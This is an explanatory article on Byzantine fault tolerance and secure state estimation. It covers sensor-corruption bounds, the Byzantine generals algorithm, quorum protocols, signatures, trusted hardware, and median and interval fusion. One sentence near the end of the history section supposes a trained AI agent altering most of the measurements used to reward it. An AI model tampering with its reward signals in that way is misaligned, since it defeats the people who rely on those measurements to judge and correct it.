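# Byzantine Fault Tolerance and Secure State Estimation: How Many Corrupted Sensors a System Can Withstand

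## Corrupted sensors and what it means to tolerate them

Byzantine fault tolerance and secure state estimation are engineering theories of systems that must keep working while some of their parts supply false information. Byzantine fault tolerance is the part of distributed computing that deals with groups of computers that have to reach a common decision. In control theory, secure state estimation means working out the true condition of a physical system, such as a power grid, when an attacker may control some of its sensors. Researchers in both fields have proved exact limits on how many corrupted parts a system of a given size can withstand.

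In the simplest case, a room has three thermometers, at most one is corrupted, and the working ones all read the same. If they read 20, 20 and 35 degrees, the room is at 20, because a room at 35 would mean two were corrupted. With only two thermometers, reading 20 and 35, we can tell that one is corrupted but not which one, so the room could be at either temperature.

Even working thermometers give slightly different readings, so a practical rule for three is to take the median, the middle reading. If one thermometer is corrupted, the median still equals one of the two working thermometers' readings or falls between them, so it is good enough to use.

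### Worst-case guarantees

A system has n sensors or replicas, of which up to f may be corrupted. A replica is one of several computers that run the same service and must reach the same decisions. Components that work as designed are called honest. The designer fixes f in advance, without knowing which components will be corrupted or whether any will be.

A Byzantine fault is a fault with no restriction on behaviour. A component with such a fault may send false values, stop sending them, coordinate with other corrupted components, or work perfectly for a year before it misbehaves. It may also equivocate, which means sending conflicting messages to different recipients. None of this requires an attacker. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) gives the example of a faulty input unit that puts a marginal signal on a wire, which some processors read as 0 and others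 as 1. *Cyber-Physical Attacks in Power Networks* (2011) treats genuine failures as a special case of attacks, which is useful because a bound that holds against f attacked components then also holds against f broken ones.

A worst-case guarantee holds for every choice of f components and for everything those components might do. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, put this in a form that control engineers can calculate with. Each sensor delivers its true reading plus an error. The error is zero for an honest sensor and can be any real number for an attacked one. What the reader wants is the system's state, the set of numbers (position and velocity, say) that, with the laws of motion, fixes how the system evolves. A decoder is a procedure that turns readings into an estimate of the state. It corrects f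 errors if it returns the true state

- for every possible state,
- for every set of at most f attacked sensors, and
- for every sequence of errors on those sensors.

The designer first commits to one decoder, which must then withstand all the attacks, including those by an attacker who knows exactly how it works. The decoder receives the same false number whether the attacker has taken over the sensor or only the link that carries its signal.

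Among older methods in control engineering, robust control assumes that disturbances stay within a known size, and stochastic control assumes that they follow a known probability distribution. Fawzi and colleagues dropped both assumptions because an attacker has no reason to respect either. Wensley, Lamport and colleagues (1978) had taken much the same position three decades earlier in *SIFT*, their design for an aircraft computer, though they did not have an attacker in mind. The computer had to fail so rarely that no test could measure the failure rate, so they had to prove its reliability mathematically. They would rule out a type of failure only if they could show that it was sufficiently improbable. Otherwise, they planned for the worst possible behaviour, "even though that behavior may seem unrealistically malicious".

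All of this assumes that at most f sensors are corrupted. If two of the three thermometers are corrupted and both read 35, a majority vote returns 35 with no indication that anything is wrong.

### Agreement, correction and detection

An engineer who says a system "tolerates" f corrupted components may mean any of three things, and the number of components the system needs depends on which one is meant.

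Correction recovers the true value despite the corruption. When one trusted reader receives all the readings of a single quantity, 2f+1 sensors are enough to tolerate up to f corrupted ones. At least f+1 sensors are uncorrupted and show the true value, while a false value can appear on at most f. The reader therefore accepts the value that at least f+1 sensors show.

Detection establishes only that some sensor is corrupted. For this, f+1 sensors are enough, because at least one is uncorrupted and any false reading will disagree with it. Corrupted sensors that happen to report the true value go undetected, but they do no harm while they report it. Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel (2006), in *The Case for Byzantine Fault Detection*, arrived at the same number for computers that check each other's work. In their design, each computer keeps a signed log of its messages and others audit it.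 If f+1 different computers audit the log, at least one of them is honest. The signed log also proves which computer was at fault, which a disagreement between two thermometers cannot do.

Detection needs fewer components than masking a fault, but Haeberlen and colleagues concede that it is also weaker and is no use against irreversible damage, such as the deletion of every copy of an important document. It suits systems that can return to a recent backup. A heating controller that detects that one of its two thermometers is wrong can shut down the boiler or call a technician, but it cannot keep the room at 20 degrees.

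Agreement means that all honest parties reach the same decision, whether or not that decision is true of the world. It is needed when there are several readers, because a corrupted component can then equivocate, giving different readers different values. Wensley and colleagues showed how this defeats the median rule, which works well for a single reader. Three computers keep their clocks together by each setting its own clock to the median of the three times it sees. Clocks A and B work, and A is slightly behind B. Clock C is faulty. A sees it as slightly behind A, and B sees it as slightly ahead of B. Each working clock is then the median of the times it sees, so neither adjusts, and the two drift apart until the system fails. No other rule for three clocks would help. Pease, Shostak and Lamport (1980), in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, proved that exact agreement is possible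 with 3f+1 parties and impossible with fewer, as long as a corrupted party can misreport what others told it. Digital signatures expose such misreporting and so reduce the number of parties needed.

| Requirement | Simplest setting | Smallest n | With f = 1 | With f = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement: all honest parties decide alike | Several readers exchanging messages without signatures | 3f+1 | 4 | 7 |
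| Correction: the true value comes out | One trusted reader, one fixed quantity | 2f+1 | 3 | 5 |
| Detection: a false value cannot pass unnoticed | One trusted reader, one fixed quantity | f+1 | 2 | 3 |

Agreement needs the most components, even though it doesn't guarantee that the agreed value is true, because there is no trusted reader. A single reader gets one number from each sensor, so equivocation cannot arise. Several readers may each have received something different, so they have to compare what they received, and some of them may themselves be corrupted. The letter n also counts different things in the table. It counts parties that exchange messages in the row for agreement, and sensors in the other two rows. Haeberlen and colleagues similarly note that their f+1 figure does not contradict the 3f+1 bound, because their detectors never need the computers to agree.

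Confusing agreement with correction is the more dangerous mistake in practice. Four replicas connected to one broken thermometer can run an agreement procedure flawlessly and all accept its false reading of 35 degrees. Lamport and colleagues noted that a faulty input device may supply meaningless values, and that their method can then guarantee only that every honest processor uses the same meaningless value. They recommended several separate devices for important inputs, but added that the processors reading those devices still need to reach agreement. A designer who wants both agreement and correct readings has to work out separately how many sensors and how many computers the system needs.

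### Two worlds that look the same

All these limits rest on the same form of argument. It starts with two worlds that each have at most f corrupted components and give the reader exactly the same readings. Any procedure that uses only those readings must give the same answer in both worlds. If the two worlds require different answers, the procedure is wrong in at least one of them, so no procedure can offer the guarantee.

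If n = 2f, half of the thermometers could read 20 and the other half 35. These readings fit both a room at 20 with the second half corrupted and a room at 35 with the first half corrupted, so correction is impossible with 2f sensors and 2f+1 is the minimum. If n = f and every thermometer reads 35, the room may be at 35 with no corruption or at 20 with every thermometer corrupted, so detection is impossible with f sensors. The bound for agreement follows from a similar argument, though the indistinguishable cases are harder to construct. An honest party sees the same messages whether the original sender sent conflicting messages or a fellow recipient is misreporting what the sender said.

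An argument of this kind does not depend on how the procedure works, so more computing power or a cleverer algorithm cannot get around it. Randomising does not help much either. Given readings of 20 and 35, a randomised rule has the same probability of answering 20 in both worlds, so in at least one of them it is right at most half the time.

Control theorists define attacks as undetectable or unidentifiable according to what else could have produced the same output. *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2012) calls a set of attacked components undetectable if some attack on it produces an output that, at every moment, matches one the system could produce without an attack. An operator then cannot tell that anything is wrong. It calls the set unidentifiable if some attack on it produces the same output as an attack on a different set of the same size or smaller,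 so that an operator cannot tell which components were attacked. Fawzi and colleagues similarly state that recovery fails if and only if two different states, each combined with at most f attacked sensors, can explain the same data.

Lynch (1989), in *A Hundred Impossibility Proofs for Distributed Computing*, collected more than 100 impossibility results and found that they all rest on one basic idea. Each process knows only what it can see locally, so it behaves the same way in any two situations that look the same to it.

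The argument also shows that to tolerate more corruption with the same n, a designer has to make one of the two worlds impossible. Signatures rule out the worlds in which a party passes on an altered message undetected. Fawzi and colleagues mention other options they did not pursue, such as prior knowledge of the range in which the state must lie, or a limit on the attacker's energy. For example, if the room cannot reach 35 degrees, two thermometers reading 20 and 35 are enough to determine the temperature. Each exclusion is an extra assumption, though, and the guarantee fails if that assumption is false.

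The argument proves only that fewer components are not enough. Showing that a given number is enough requires a procedure that works, such as the majority rule for 2f+1 thermometers. The argument is also easy to get wrong. Lamport and colleagues had seen equally plausible "proofs" of false results about agreement, and they knew of no area of computer science or mathematics where informal reasoning was more likely to lead to errors. Anyone checking such an argument should confirm that each world has at most f corrupted components and that the readings are identical, not merely similar.

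### Where the two fields came from

The work on agreement grew out of aviation. In the 1970s NASA was studying fuel-saving aircraft with such small stability margins that they would need computers to fly safely, and it paid the research institute SRI International to design SIFT (Software Implemented Fault Tolerance). Lamport recalled in a later note on the 1980 paper that, before its proof, people generally assumed three processors could tolerate one faulty processor. The name "Byzantine" came in 1982. Lamport had noticed that problems with a story attached get more attention, so he recast this one as a problem of generals, some of them traitors, who must agree on a plan of attack. According to his note on *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, the generals were Albanian until a colleague advised him to find another name.

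Control researchers took up the problem about thirty years later, with real attackers in mind. Fawzi and colleagues cite an intruder who got into the sewage controls of Maroochy Shire in Queensland, Australia, in January 2000 and flooded a park, a river and the grounds of a hotel with a million litres of sewage. They also cite Stuxnet, a virus aimed at Siemens industrial control systems. They drew on the mathematics of error-correcting codes, which already dealt with recovering a message from partly false data. *Sparsity in control problems* (2026), a survey of the field, restates the limit they proved, which is that nobody can recover the state once an attacker controls more than half of the sensors.

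Both fields assume that the attacker controls a limited share of the components, and that the designer can say in advance how large that share may be. It is an open question whether their bounds still help when the attacker is a trained AI agent that can alter most of the measurements used to reward it.

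## How many replicas are needed to agree

The 3f+1 bound for agreement comes from a problem about an army. In the version that Lamport and colleagues published in 1982, a commanding general sends an order, "attack" or "retreat", to n−1 lieutenants. Up to f of the n generals are traitors, and the commander may be one of them. The generals need a procedure that meets two conditions:

- All loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
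- If the commander is loyal, every loyal lieutenant obeys the order that the commander sent.

If the commander is a traitor, only the first condition applies, so the loyal lieutenants can obey either order as long as they all obey the same one.

In a computer system, the commander is whatever supplies an input, such as a sensor, and the lieutenants are the processors that read it. Often every party has its own value to contribute, as when several computers compare clocks. The parties then run the procedure once with each party as commander, and every honest party ends up with the same list of n values. Pease and colleagues, who had posed the problem in this form two years earlier, pointed out that the list need not show who is faulty. The entry for a faulty party may be anything, as long as all honest parties hold the same entry. The honest parties can then apply the same rule to the list,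 such as taking the median, and get exactly the same result.

The generals exchange what Lamport and colleagues call oral messages. Every message sent arrives, and the recipient knows who sent it and can tell when an expected message has not come. The sender completely controls the contents, so a traitor can misreport what another general said.

### Three parties cannot tolerate one traitor

A commander sends an order to each of two lieutenants, and each lieutenant tells the other which order it received. The table shows three situations, each with one traitor.

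| Traitor | Commander tells Lieutenant 1 | Commander tells Lieutenant 2 | Lieutenant 1 tells Lieutenant 2 | Lieutenant 2 tells Lieutenant 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lieutenant 2 | attack | attack | "he said attack" | "he said retreat" |
| Commander | attack | retreat | "he said attack" | "he said retreat" |
| Lieutenant 1 | retreat | retreat | "he said attack" | "he said retreat" |

If Lieutenant 2 is the traitor and the loyal commander orders an attack, Lieutenant 1 must attack. If Lieutenant 1 is the traitor and the loyal commander orders a retreat, Lieutenant 2 must retreat. Now suppose the commander is the traitor and orders Lieutenant 1 to attack and Lieutenant 2 to retreat. Each lieutenant hears exactly what it would hear if the other were the traitor, so Lieutenant 1 attacks and Lieutenant 2 retreats, even though both are loyal.

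Pease and colleagues proved that further questioning would not expose the traitor, even with an unlimited number of rounds. In their construction, a traitorous commander keeps treating Lieutenant 1 as a loyal commander who had ordered an attack would, and Lieutenant 2 as a loyal commander who had ordered a retreat would. A traitorous lieutenant likewise keeps behaving as a loyal one would after receiving the opposite order. A loyal lieutenant therefore cannot tell from the messages whether the traitor is the commander or the other lieutenant.

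The general case reduces to the case of three generals and one traitor. Suppose a procedure let six generals reach agreement despite two traitors among them. Three generals could then run it among themselves, each playing two of the six. A traitor among the three would control only two of the six, so the three would reach agreement despite the traitor. That is impossible, so no such procedure exists. The same argument works whenever n is at most 3f, because the parties can then be divided into three groups of no more than f each.

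Lamport and colleagues also showed that three generals cannot tolerate one traitor even if they need only approximate agreement, a relaxation that would appeal to anyone who works with measurements. In this version, the commander orders a time of attack, and the loyal lieutenants must attack within ten minutes of each other and, if the commander is loyal, within ten minutes of the time ordered. If three generals could do this with one traitor, they could also solve the exact problem, which is impossible. The commander would send 1:00 to mean attack and 2:00 to mean retreat. A lieutenant who settled on a time of 1:10 or earlier would attack, and one who settled on 1:50 or later would retreat. A lieutenant with a time in between would ask the other and copy its decision, or retreat if the other had not decided either. Since the times of two loyal lieutenants are never more than ten minutes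 apart, one cannot decide to attack while the other decides to retreat.

These results took time to reach aircraft designers. In a later note on the paper by Pease and colleagues, Lamport says a former Boeing employee told him that the company's passenger-plane designers had known of the problem since 1986. According to the employee, those working on Boeing's military aircraft and on the space station in the late 1980s and early 1990s did not understand it.

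### The oral-messages algorithm with four parties

One more lieutenant is enough to tolerate the traitor. The algorithm for n = 4 and f = 1 has three steps:

1. The commander sends an order to each of the three lieutenants.
2. Each lieutenant tells the other two which order it received.
3. Each lieutenant now holds three reports of the order, one direct and two relayed, and obeys the majority.

A lieutenant that receives nothing when it expects a message treats the missing message as "retreat".

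Suppose first that Lieutenant 3 is the traitor. The commander sends "attack" to all three lieutenants. Lieutenants 1 and 2 each pass "attack" to the other two, but Lieutenant 3 tells them both that the order was "retreat". Lieutenants 1 and 2 each hold two reports of "attack" and one of "retreat", so both attack, as the commander ordered.

Now suppose the commander is the traitor and sends "attack" to Lieutenants 1 and 2 and "retreat" to Lieutenant 3. All three lieutenants are loyal and relay what they heard. Each ends up with the same three reports, two for "attack" and one for "retreat", so all three attack.

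| Traitor | Loyal lieutenant | From the commander | Relayed by the others | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lieutenant 3 | 1 | attack | attack (from 2), retreat (from 3) | attack |
| Lieutenant 3 | 2 | attack | attack (from 1), retreat (from 3) | attack |
| Commander | 1 | attack | attack (from 2), retreat (from 3) | attack |
| Commander | 2 | attack | attack (from 1), retreat (from 3) | attack |
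| Commander | 3 | retreat | attack (from 1), attack (from 2) | attack |

Lieutenant 1 receives identical messages in the two runs and never learns who the traitor is. With three parties, this made it impossible to guarantee agreement, because the situations the lieutenant could not tell apart required different actions. With four parties, the lieutenant can act correctly without knowing who the traitor is, because attacking is right in both runs.

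For larger f, a simple exchange of reports is not enough, because a traitorous lieutenant can help a traitorous commander by relaying different orders to different colleagues. Each lieutenant therefore passes on its order by acting as commander in a smaller run of the same algorithm, designed for f−1 traitors. This takes f+1 rounds, and the number of messages grows very quickly, reaching (n−1)(n−2)…(n−f−1) in the last round.

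| f | n | Rounds | Messages needed for one order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 9 |
| 2 | 7 | 3 | 156 |
| 3 | 10 | 4 | 3,609 |

No deterministic procedure can guarantee agreement in fewer than f+1 rounds, but the large number of messages is avoidable. *An Efficient Algorithm for Byzantine Agreement without Authentication* (Dolev, Fischer and colleagues, 1982) uses 2f+3 rounds and, for n = 3f+1, a total number of bits that grows only as f³ log f. Once f+1 others support a claim, a party repeats it even without having witnessed it, since at least one of those supporters must be honest. The party treats the claim as confirmed at 2f+1 supporters, since at least f+1 of them are honest and their support is enough to bring in every other honest party. According to *Optimal Subcubic Byzantine Agreement with Plain PKI* (2026), Dolev and Reischuk proved that the communication needed by any deterministic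 protocol grows at least as n², while randomised protocols that succeed with high probability can get close to n.

In an aircraft or spacecraft, the number of rounds may matter more than the number of messages. In *IGOR*, a design for flight computers, Loveless, Dreslinski and colleagues estimate that one round can take several milliseconds, so agreeing on sensor data can take more than 10 milliseconds even for small f. The total delay from sensor to actuator (the device, such as a thruster, that carries out a command) is then often 1.5 to 2 times that of an unreplicated computer. IGOR saves time by starting computations on every sensor's reading at once, while the replicas are still agreeing on which result to keep.

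A designer also has to count failed communication lines. A broken line between two processors looks the same as a fault in one of them, so Lamport and colleagues guarantee only that their oral-messages algorithm withstands a total of f failures, counting both processors and lines. With exactly 3f+1 processors, the algorithm also needs a direct line between every pair.

The honest parties get no warning if there are more than f traitors. Suppose four generals expect at most one traitor, but both the commander and Lieutenant 3 are traitors. They tell Lieutenant 1 "attack" and Lieutenant 2 "retreat". After Lieutenants 1 and 2 exchange reports, each has heard its own order from two generals and the opposite order from one, who could be the expected traitor. Lieutenant 1 attacks and Lieutenant 2 retreats. Dolev and colleagues observed that this lack of warning is inherent in the problem, not a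 defect of a particular algorithm.

### Counting again with quorums

The Byzantine generals algorithm requires each general to know how long to wait before concluding that a message is missing. On the internet, an attacker may be able to delay an honest replica's messages until the others conclude that it is faulty, even without taking it over. Castro and Liskov (1999), in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, designed a protocol for replicated services, such as file servers, in which delays can halt progress but cannot make honest replicas disagree. This protocol also needs 3f+1 replicas to tolerate f faulty ones.

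Up to f of the n replicas may never answer, so the service must be able to proceed after hearing from n−f of them. But the f that did not answer may be honest and merely slow, in which case up to f of those that did answer may be corrupted. Suppose one set of n−f replicas stores a new value and a later request goes to another set of n−f. The two sets share at least n−2f replicas, and up to f of those may be corrupted, which leaves at least n−3f honest ones. At least one honest replica must be in both sets, or the later request might miss the new value, so n must be greater than 3f. *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance and Proactive Recovery* (Castro and Liskov, 2002) gives this argument.

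A quorum is a set of replicas large enough to act on. With n = 3f+1 replicas, at most f of them corrupted, a quorum has 2f+1 members. Two quorums have 4f+2 members in total, counting shared ones twice. Since only 3f+1 replicas exist, the two quorums share at least f+1. At most f of those are corrupted, so at least one is honest. At least 2f+1 replicas are honest, so the corrupted ones cannot prevent a quorum from forming by staying silent.

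For n = 4, a quorum is any three replicas. Suppose the replicas are A, B, C and D, and C is corrupted. If A, B and C accept one request as number 17 in the queue, a conflicting request would need three supporters for the same position. Any three replicas include A or B, and both are honest and have already supported the first request, so the conflicting request cannot get a quorum. With only three replicas, the service would have to proceed on two answers. A and C could then accept one request while B and C accept another, because the only replica in both pairs, C, is corrupted and can support both requests.

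The protocol uses this overlap twice. One replica, the primary, numbers each request and sends it to the rest, and each replica that accepts the number tells all the others. Once a replica has matching messages from a quorum, it announces that it is ready to commit, and it executes the request after a quorum has announced the same. If the primary fails, a new one collects reports from a quorum, and the second exchange ensures that this quorum includes an honest replica that knows about any request already executed. The client accepts a result when f+1 replicas return it, since at least one of them is honest.

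Castro and Liskov's replicated file system was only 3% slower than a standard unreplicated one in their 1999 tests. They warned against adding replicas beyond 3f+1, because the extra ones slow the system down without letting it tolerate more faults. A system with five or six replicas still tolerates only one corrupted member, and tolerating two requires seven. The count also assumes that replicas fail independently, but four copies of the same faulty software do not. Newer protocols rely on the same arithmetic. *Simple-IT* (2026), for example, assumes f < n/3 and uses quorums of n−f.

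*From Viewstamped Replication to Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Liskov, 2010) explains that 2f+1 replicas are enough if replicas can crash but never send false information. Two quorums of f+1 replicas may then share only one member, but one is enough because its report is always true. Protecting against false reports therefore requires f more replicas.

### Signatures and trusted hardware

The three-general proof depends on a lieutenant being able to misquote the commander. If the commander signs each order, and nobody can forge a loyal general's signature or alter a signed order without detection, a lieutenant who claims to have received a retreat order must show the signed order. In the signed-messages algorithm of Lamport and colleagues, each lieutenant adds its own signature to any order it has not seen before and passes it on. If a traitorous commander signs "attack" for one lieutenant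 and "retreat" for the other, both lieutenants soon hold both orders and can see that the commander is a traitor. They then apply the same fixed rule for choosing between conflicting orders, so they still agree.

This works for any number f of traitors, given f+1 rounds. A traitor might try to reveal a second order to one lieutenant too late for anyone to pass it on. But an order that arrives in the last round must carry the signatures of the commander and f lieutenants. If the commander is one of the f traitors, at least one of those lieutenants is loyal and has already sent the order to everyone.

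After the replicas agree on an order, they compute outputs from it, and the recipient must take a majority vote. The honest outputs must outnumber the false ones, so even with signatures the system needs 2f+1 replicas, or three for f = 1. The same number is enough if the sensor that supplies the input cannot sign. Each replica then signs a statement of what the sensor sent it, all replicas collect the same statements, and the honest majority determines the result.

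Engineers disagree about whether to rely on signatures in aircraft. In his note, Lamport complains that people reject signatures as needing too much computation, when protection against random failures can require very little. The 1982 paper gives an example in which a processor multiplies each message by a secret odd number and keeps the remainder after division by P, a large power of two. A malfunctioning processor would produce the right result by chance about once in P attempts. Lamport regretted that designers who reject signatures install 3f+1 processors where 2f+1 would do. Loveless and colleagues report that designers of safety-critical systems typically do not accept cryptographic methods as sufficient protection, and they built IGOR without any. With the f additional processors, designers do not have to argue that forgery is sufficiently improbable.

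Signatures do not reduce the number of replicas needed if the designer does not know how long messages may take. In *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (1988), Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer studied networks in which a limit on delay exists but is unknown, or starts to hold only at some unknown time. They proved that agreement there takes 3f+1 parties with or without signatures, which is why Castro and Liskov's 1999 protocol signs its messages and still needs that many. Suppose there are only three parties, and A is corrupted and sends one signed order to B and a different one to C. Messages between B and C are slow. B cannot wait for C indefinitely, since C may have crashed, so B acts on the order it has, and C does the same. They can prove that A cheated only when they later exchange the signed orders, after both have acted.

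A corrupted replica can also exploit delay by resetting its state. *On Latency-Optimal Implementations of the Timestamp Object* (2026) applies this to a service that hands out timestamps in order, and proves that the service needs more than 3f processes even with signatures. The corrupted processes serve one group correctly, then return to their initial state and serve another group as if the first had made no requests, using only genuine signatures throughout.

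Trusted hardware can prevent equivocation, whereas signatures alone can only expose it afterwards. The hardware usually contains a counter in a part of the processor that the rest of the machine cannot tamper with. The counter attaches a number to each outgoing message and never uses a number twice. *Efficient Byzantine Fault Tolerance using Trusted Execution Environment* (2021) illustrates the problem with three replicas. The primary, A, is corrupted. It sends different proposals to B and C, along with a vote for whichever proposal each one received. B and C each count two votes out of three and execute conflicting requests. With the counter, A has to give the two proposals different numbers. If B receives message 1 and C receives message 2, C detects the gap and waits for message 1 before continuing.

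The counter reduces the number of replicas needed from 3f+1 to 2f+1. Two quorums of f+1 may now have only a corrupted replica in common, but that replica can no longer send them conflicting messages. *Scalable Byzantine Consensus via Hardware-assisted Secret Sharing* (2016) describes an earlier protocol of this kind, MinBFT, which also cut the number of communication phases from three to two. Researchers disagree about whether using fewer replicas is worthwhile. *Vivisecting the Dissection* (2023) responds to critics who alleged that protocols with 2f+1 replicas have problems with responsiveness, safety and parallelism, and who would rather use the hardware to speed up systems with 3f+1. It also finds parts of the critics' protocols underspecified.

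These designs have two undisputed limits. The trusted hardware does not ensure that messages arrive, so *Classifying Trusted Hardware via Unidirectional Communication* (2021) ranks it as a weaker assumption than a known bound on message delay. The designs also assume that the protected part can crash but cannot misbehave. If an attacker breaks the counter in one of three replicas, that replica can again send conflicting messages to the other two, as A did.

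| What corrupted parties can do | Limit on delay known | Limit on delay unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Crash only | f+1 | 2f+1 |
| Anything, with oral messages | 3f+1 | 3f+1 |
| Anything except forge signatures | Any number of traitors for one order; 2f+1 for a vote over outputs | 3f+1 |
| Anything except defeat a trusted counter | 2f+1 | 2f+1 |

If no limit on delay ever holds, no deterministic protocol can guarantee agreement even with a single crash.

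### When the bound applies to sensors

The 3f+1 bound applies when several computers must act alike and a sensor can send them different values, but not when one trusted computer reads every sensor. Loveless and colleagues give an example with three sensors and four replicas, where one sensor and one replica are faulty. The two working sensors send 5 and 7 to every replica. The faulty sensor sends 3 to the first replica and 8 to the others. If each replica took the median of what it received, the first would act on 5 and the rest on 7, and their internal states would differ from then on. So the replicas first run an agreement procedure on each sensor's value. The working replicas all get 5, 7 and 8, choose 7, and send the same command to the actuators, which take a majority vote in case one replica sends a wrong command.

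In this design, the 3f+1 requirement applies to the replicas, while the limit for sensors is that fewer than half may be faulty. The generals' problem counts the commander, here the sensor, among the n parties, so one sensor and three processors make four parties and tolerate one fault in total, whether in the sensor or in a processor. If the sensor and a processor could both fail, three processors are too few, because they may hold different readings and one of them is faulty. Four processors are enough. Each uses the oral-messages algorithm to report the reading it received from the sensor to the others, so all honest processors hold the same list of four reports and take the majority. If the sensor is honest, at least three of the four reports are correct.

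Some systems with several readers don't need the readers to exchange values. If all working sensors show exactly the same value and each reader sees at least 2f+1 sensors, every reader can find the true value by majority, even if the corrupted sensors send different values to different readers. But measurements of physical quantities rarely match exactly. When the working sensors' values differ slightly, a corrupted sensor can shift two readers' medians to different points within the range of those values, so the readers must exchange values if they have to act identically.

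Readers can also get different values from a sensor that broadcasts a single signal. Aircraft often carry each message over two networks in case one fails. Loveless and colleagues point out that a faulty device can send a different value on each, and some receivers will read one network first while others read the other. This can happen even when the sensor is working. Lamport and colleagues mention two processors that read a clock just as it advances, so one gets the old time and the other gets the new time.

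Replicas can agree on a false reading. The generals' second condition applies only to a loyal commander, so both conditions can hold even when every honest replica adopts a false value. Suppose two of the three sensors in the flight example are corrupted and both send 40 to all four replicas. The replicas agree on the list 5, 40 and 40, take the median, and act on 40. Adding more replicas would not change the result, because they would all use the same three sensors.

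## Combining readings of the same quantity

One trusted computer reading several sensors that measure the same quantity needs a rule for combining the readings into one value, and so do replicas that have agreed on a list of readings. The rule determines how far a corrupted sensor can shift the result.

### Averages and medians

Suppose four working thermometers read 19.8, 20.0, 20.1 and 20.3 degrees, and a fifth is corrupted. The working thermometers' readings add up to 80.2. To make the average of all five 35, the attacker must make the corrupted thermometer report 5 × 35 − 80.2 = 94.8. For an average of 22, it only has to report 29.8. With n sensors, one corrupted sensor can produce any average by reporting n times the target minus the sum of the other readings. An attacker who cannot see the other readings can estimate them from the corrupted sensor's true reading.

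In *AutoPilot*, Chen, Amiri and colleagues (2026) tested this attack on a learning program that tunes the settings of a replicated service by trial and error. Each of four replicas reports how fast the service ran, and the combined report is the reward for the current settings. One corrupted replica chose its reports so that the average reward looked the same for all settings. A learner that used the average could no longer tell good settings from bad ones, while a learner that used the median still found the best. Random false reports did less damage, because the better settings still tended to score higher. Under random reports, using the median instead of the average cut delays by 27.6%. The paper's figure for the calculated attack is 281.8%. Delays cannot fall by more than 100%, so this presumably means that averaging made them almost four times as long.

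If at most f of 2f+1 sensors are corrupted, the median of their readings always lies within the range of the honest readings. The median is number f+1 from either end of the sorted list. If it were higher than every honest reading, then it and the f readings above it would all come from corrupted sensors, which is one more than the assumed maximum. The same argument from the other end shows that the median cannot be lower than every honest reading.

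Corrupted sensors can still shift the median within that range. If three honest thermometers read 19.8, 20.0 and 20.3 and two corrupted ones both read 35, the median is 20.3, the highest honest reading. *Byzantine Game Theory* (2025) uses the term honest-range validity for the guarantee that the result stays within the range, and distinguishes it from median validity, a stronger requirement that the result be close to the median of the honest readings. Extra sensors help meet the stronger requirement. With nine sensors, two of them corrupted, the median lies between the third-lowest and fifth-lowest of the seven honest readings, so the corrupted sensors can no longer move it to the highest or lowest one.

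Statisticians measure this difference between rules with the breakdown point, the smallest share of readings that an attacker must control to move the result as far as they like. The average has a breakdown point of 1/n, which approaches zero as n grows, and the median has a breakdown point of one half. One half is the highest possible value for any rule whose result shifts by the same amount as the readings when they all shift together. The reason is the same one that makes correction impossible with 2f sensors.

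The median discards a lot of information when n is much larger than 2f+1. A trimmed mean drops the f highest and f lowest readings and averages the rest, so random errors in the remaining readings partly cancel. With exactly 2f+1 sensors, only one reading remains, and it is the median. Ren, Mo and colleagues (2019), in *Secure State Estimation with Byzantine Sensors*, studied identical sensors that take repeated readings with random noise. They judged a rule by how quickly the worst-case probability of a large error falls as readings accumulate. By this measure, the best possible rule averages each sensor's readings over time and then takes the trimmed mean of those averages.

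That result requires the same sensors to stay corrupted throughout. If the attacker could switch from one sensor to another, every sensor's long-run average might contain false readings. A median taken at each moment requires only that no more than f sensors are corrupted at that moment. Ren and colleagues also object that classical robust statistics treats bad readings as independent, even though attacked sensors can coordinate. This does not affect the median's guarantee, which holds for any f false values, however the attacker chooses them.

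### Marzullo's interval method

If a thermometer accurate to half a degree reads 20, the temperature is between 19.5 and 20.5. *Tolerating Failures of Continuous-Valued Sensors* (Marzullo, 1990) represents each sensor's reading as an interval like this one, and counts a sensor as correct if its interval contains the true value. If at most f of the n sensors are faulty, the true value lies in at least n−f of the intervals. The combined interval runs from the lowest to the highest point that at least n−f intervals cover.

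If four sensors, A to D, report [10, 12], [11, 13], [11.5, 14] and [30, 31], and f = 1, the true value must lie in at least three of the intervals.

| Range | Intervals that cover it | Number |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 11 | A | 1 |
| 11 to 11.5 | A, B | 2 |
| 11.5 to 12 | A, B, C | 3 |
| 12 to 13 | B, C | 2 |
| 13 to 14 | C | 1 |
| 30 to 31 | D | 1 |

The result is [11.5, 12], which is narrower than any of the four intervals. D does not overlap it, so D must be faulty. Taking the median of the midpoints uses less of the same data. The midpoints are 11, 12, 12.75 and 30.5, and their median is 12.375, which is outside [11.5, 12] and so cannot be the true value.

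How wide the result can be depends on the share of faulty sensors. Marzullo proved two guarantees:

- If f is less than a third of n, the result is no wider than the interval of some correct sensor.
- If f is less than half of n, the result is no wider than the (2f+1)th narrowest of all the intervals reported.

Rushby (2002), in *Formal Verification of Marzullo's Sensor Fusion Interval*, points out that the second guarantee is not much help, because the interval it refers to may come from a faulty sensor and be extremely wide. If D reports [0, 100] in the example above, the result becomes [11, 13], which is still no wider than any correct sensor's interval. Without C, only three sensors remain and the result is [10, 13], which is wider than both correct intervals.

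The damage is still limited as long as f is less than half of n. Every point that n−f intervals cover then lies in at least one correct interval, which also contains the true value, so the result cannot be wider than the two widest correct intervals combined. A designer can also set a maximum width for each sensor and discard any interval that exceeds it, which makes the second guarantee useful again. If half or more of the sensors may be faulty, the faulty ones can make the result arbitrarily wide.

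*Optimal Fault-Tolerant Data Fusion in Sensor Networks* (2022) simulated ten sensors with one to seven faulty and found that Marzullo's method performed well as long as no more than a third were faulty.

The method needs intervals wide enough to contain the true value. If a working sensor overstates its accuracy, its interval may miss that value, and the sensor then counts as one of the f faulty sensors the method can tolerate. Marzullo's intervals therefore also cover any change since the reading. If a thermometer is accurate to half a degree and the temperature can change by 0.1 degrees a minute, a ten-minute-old reading needs a margin of 1.5 degrees on either side.

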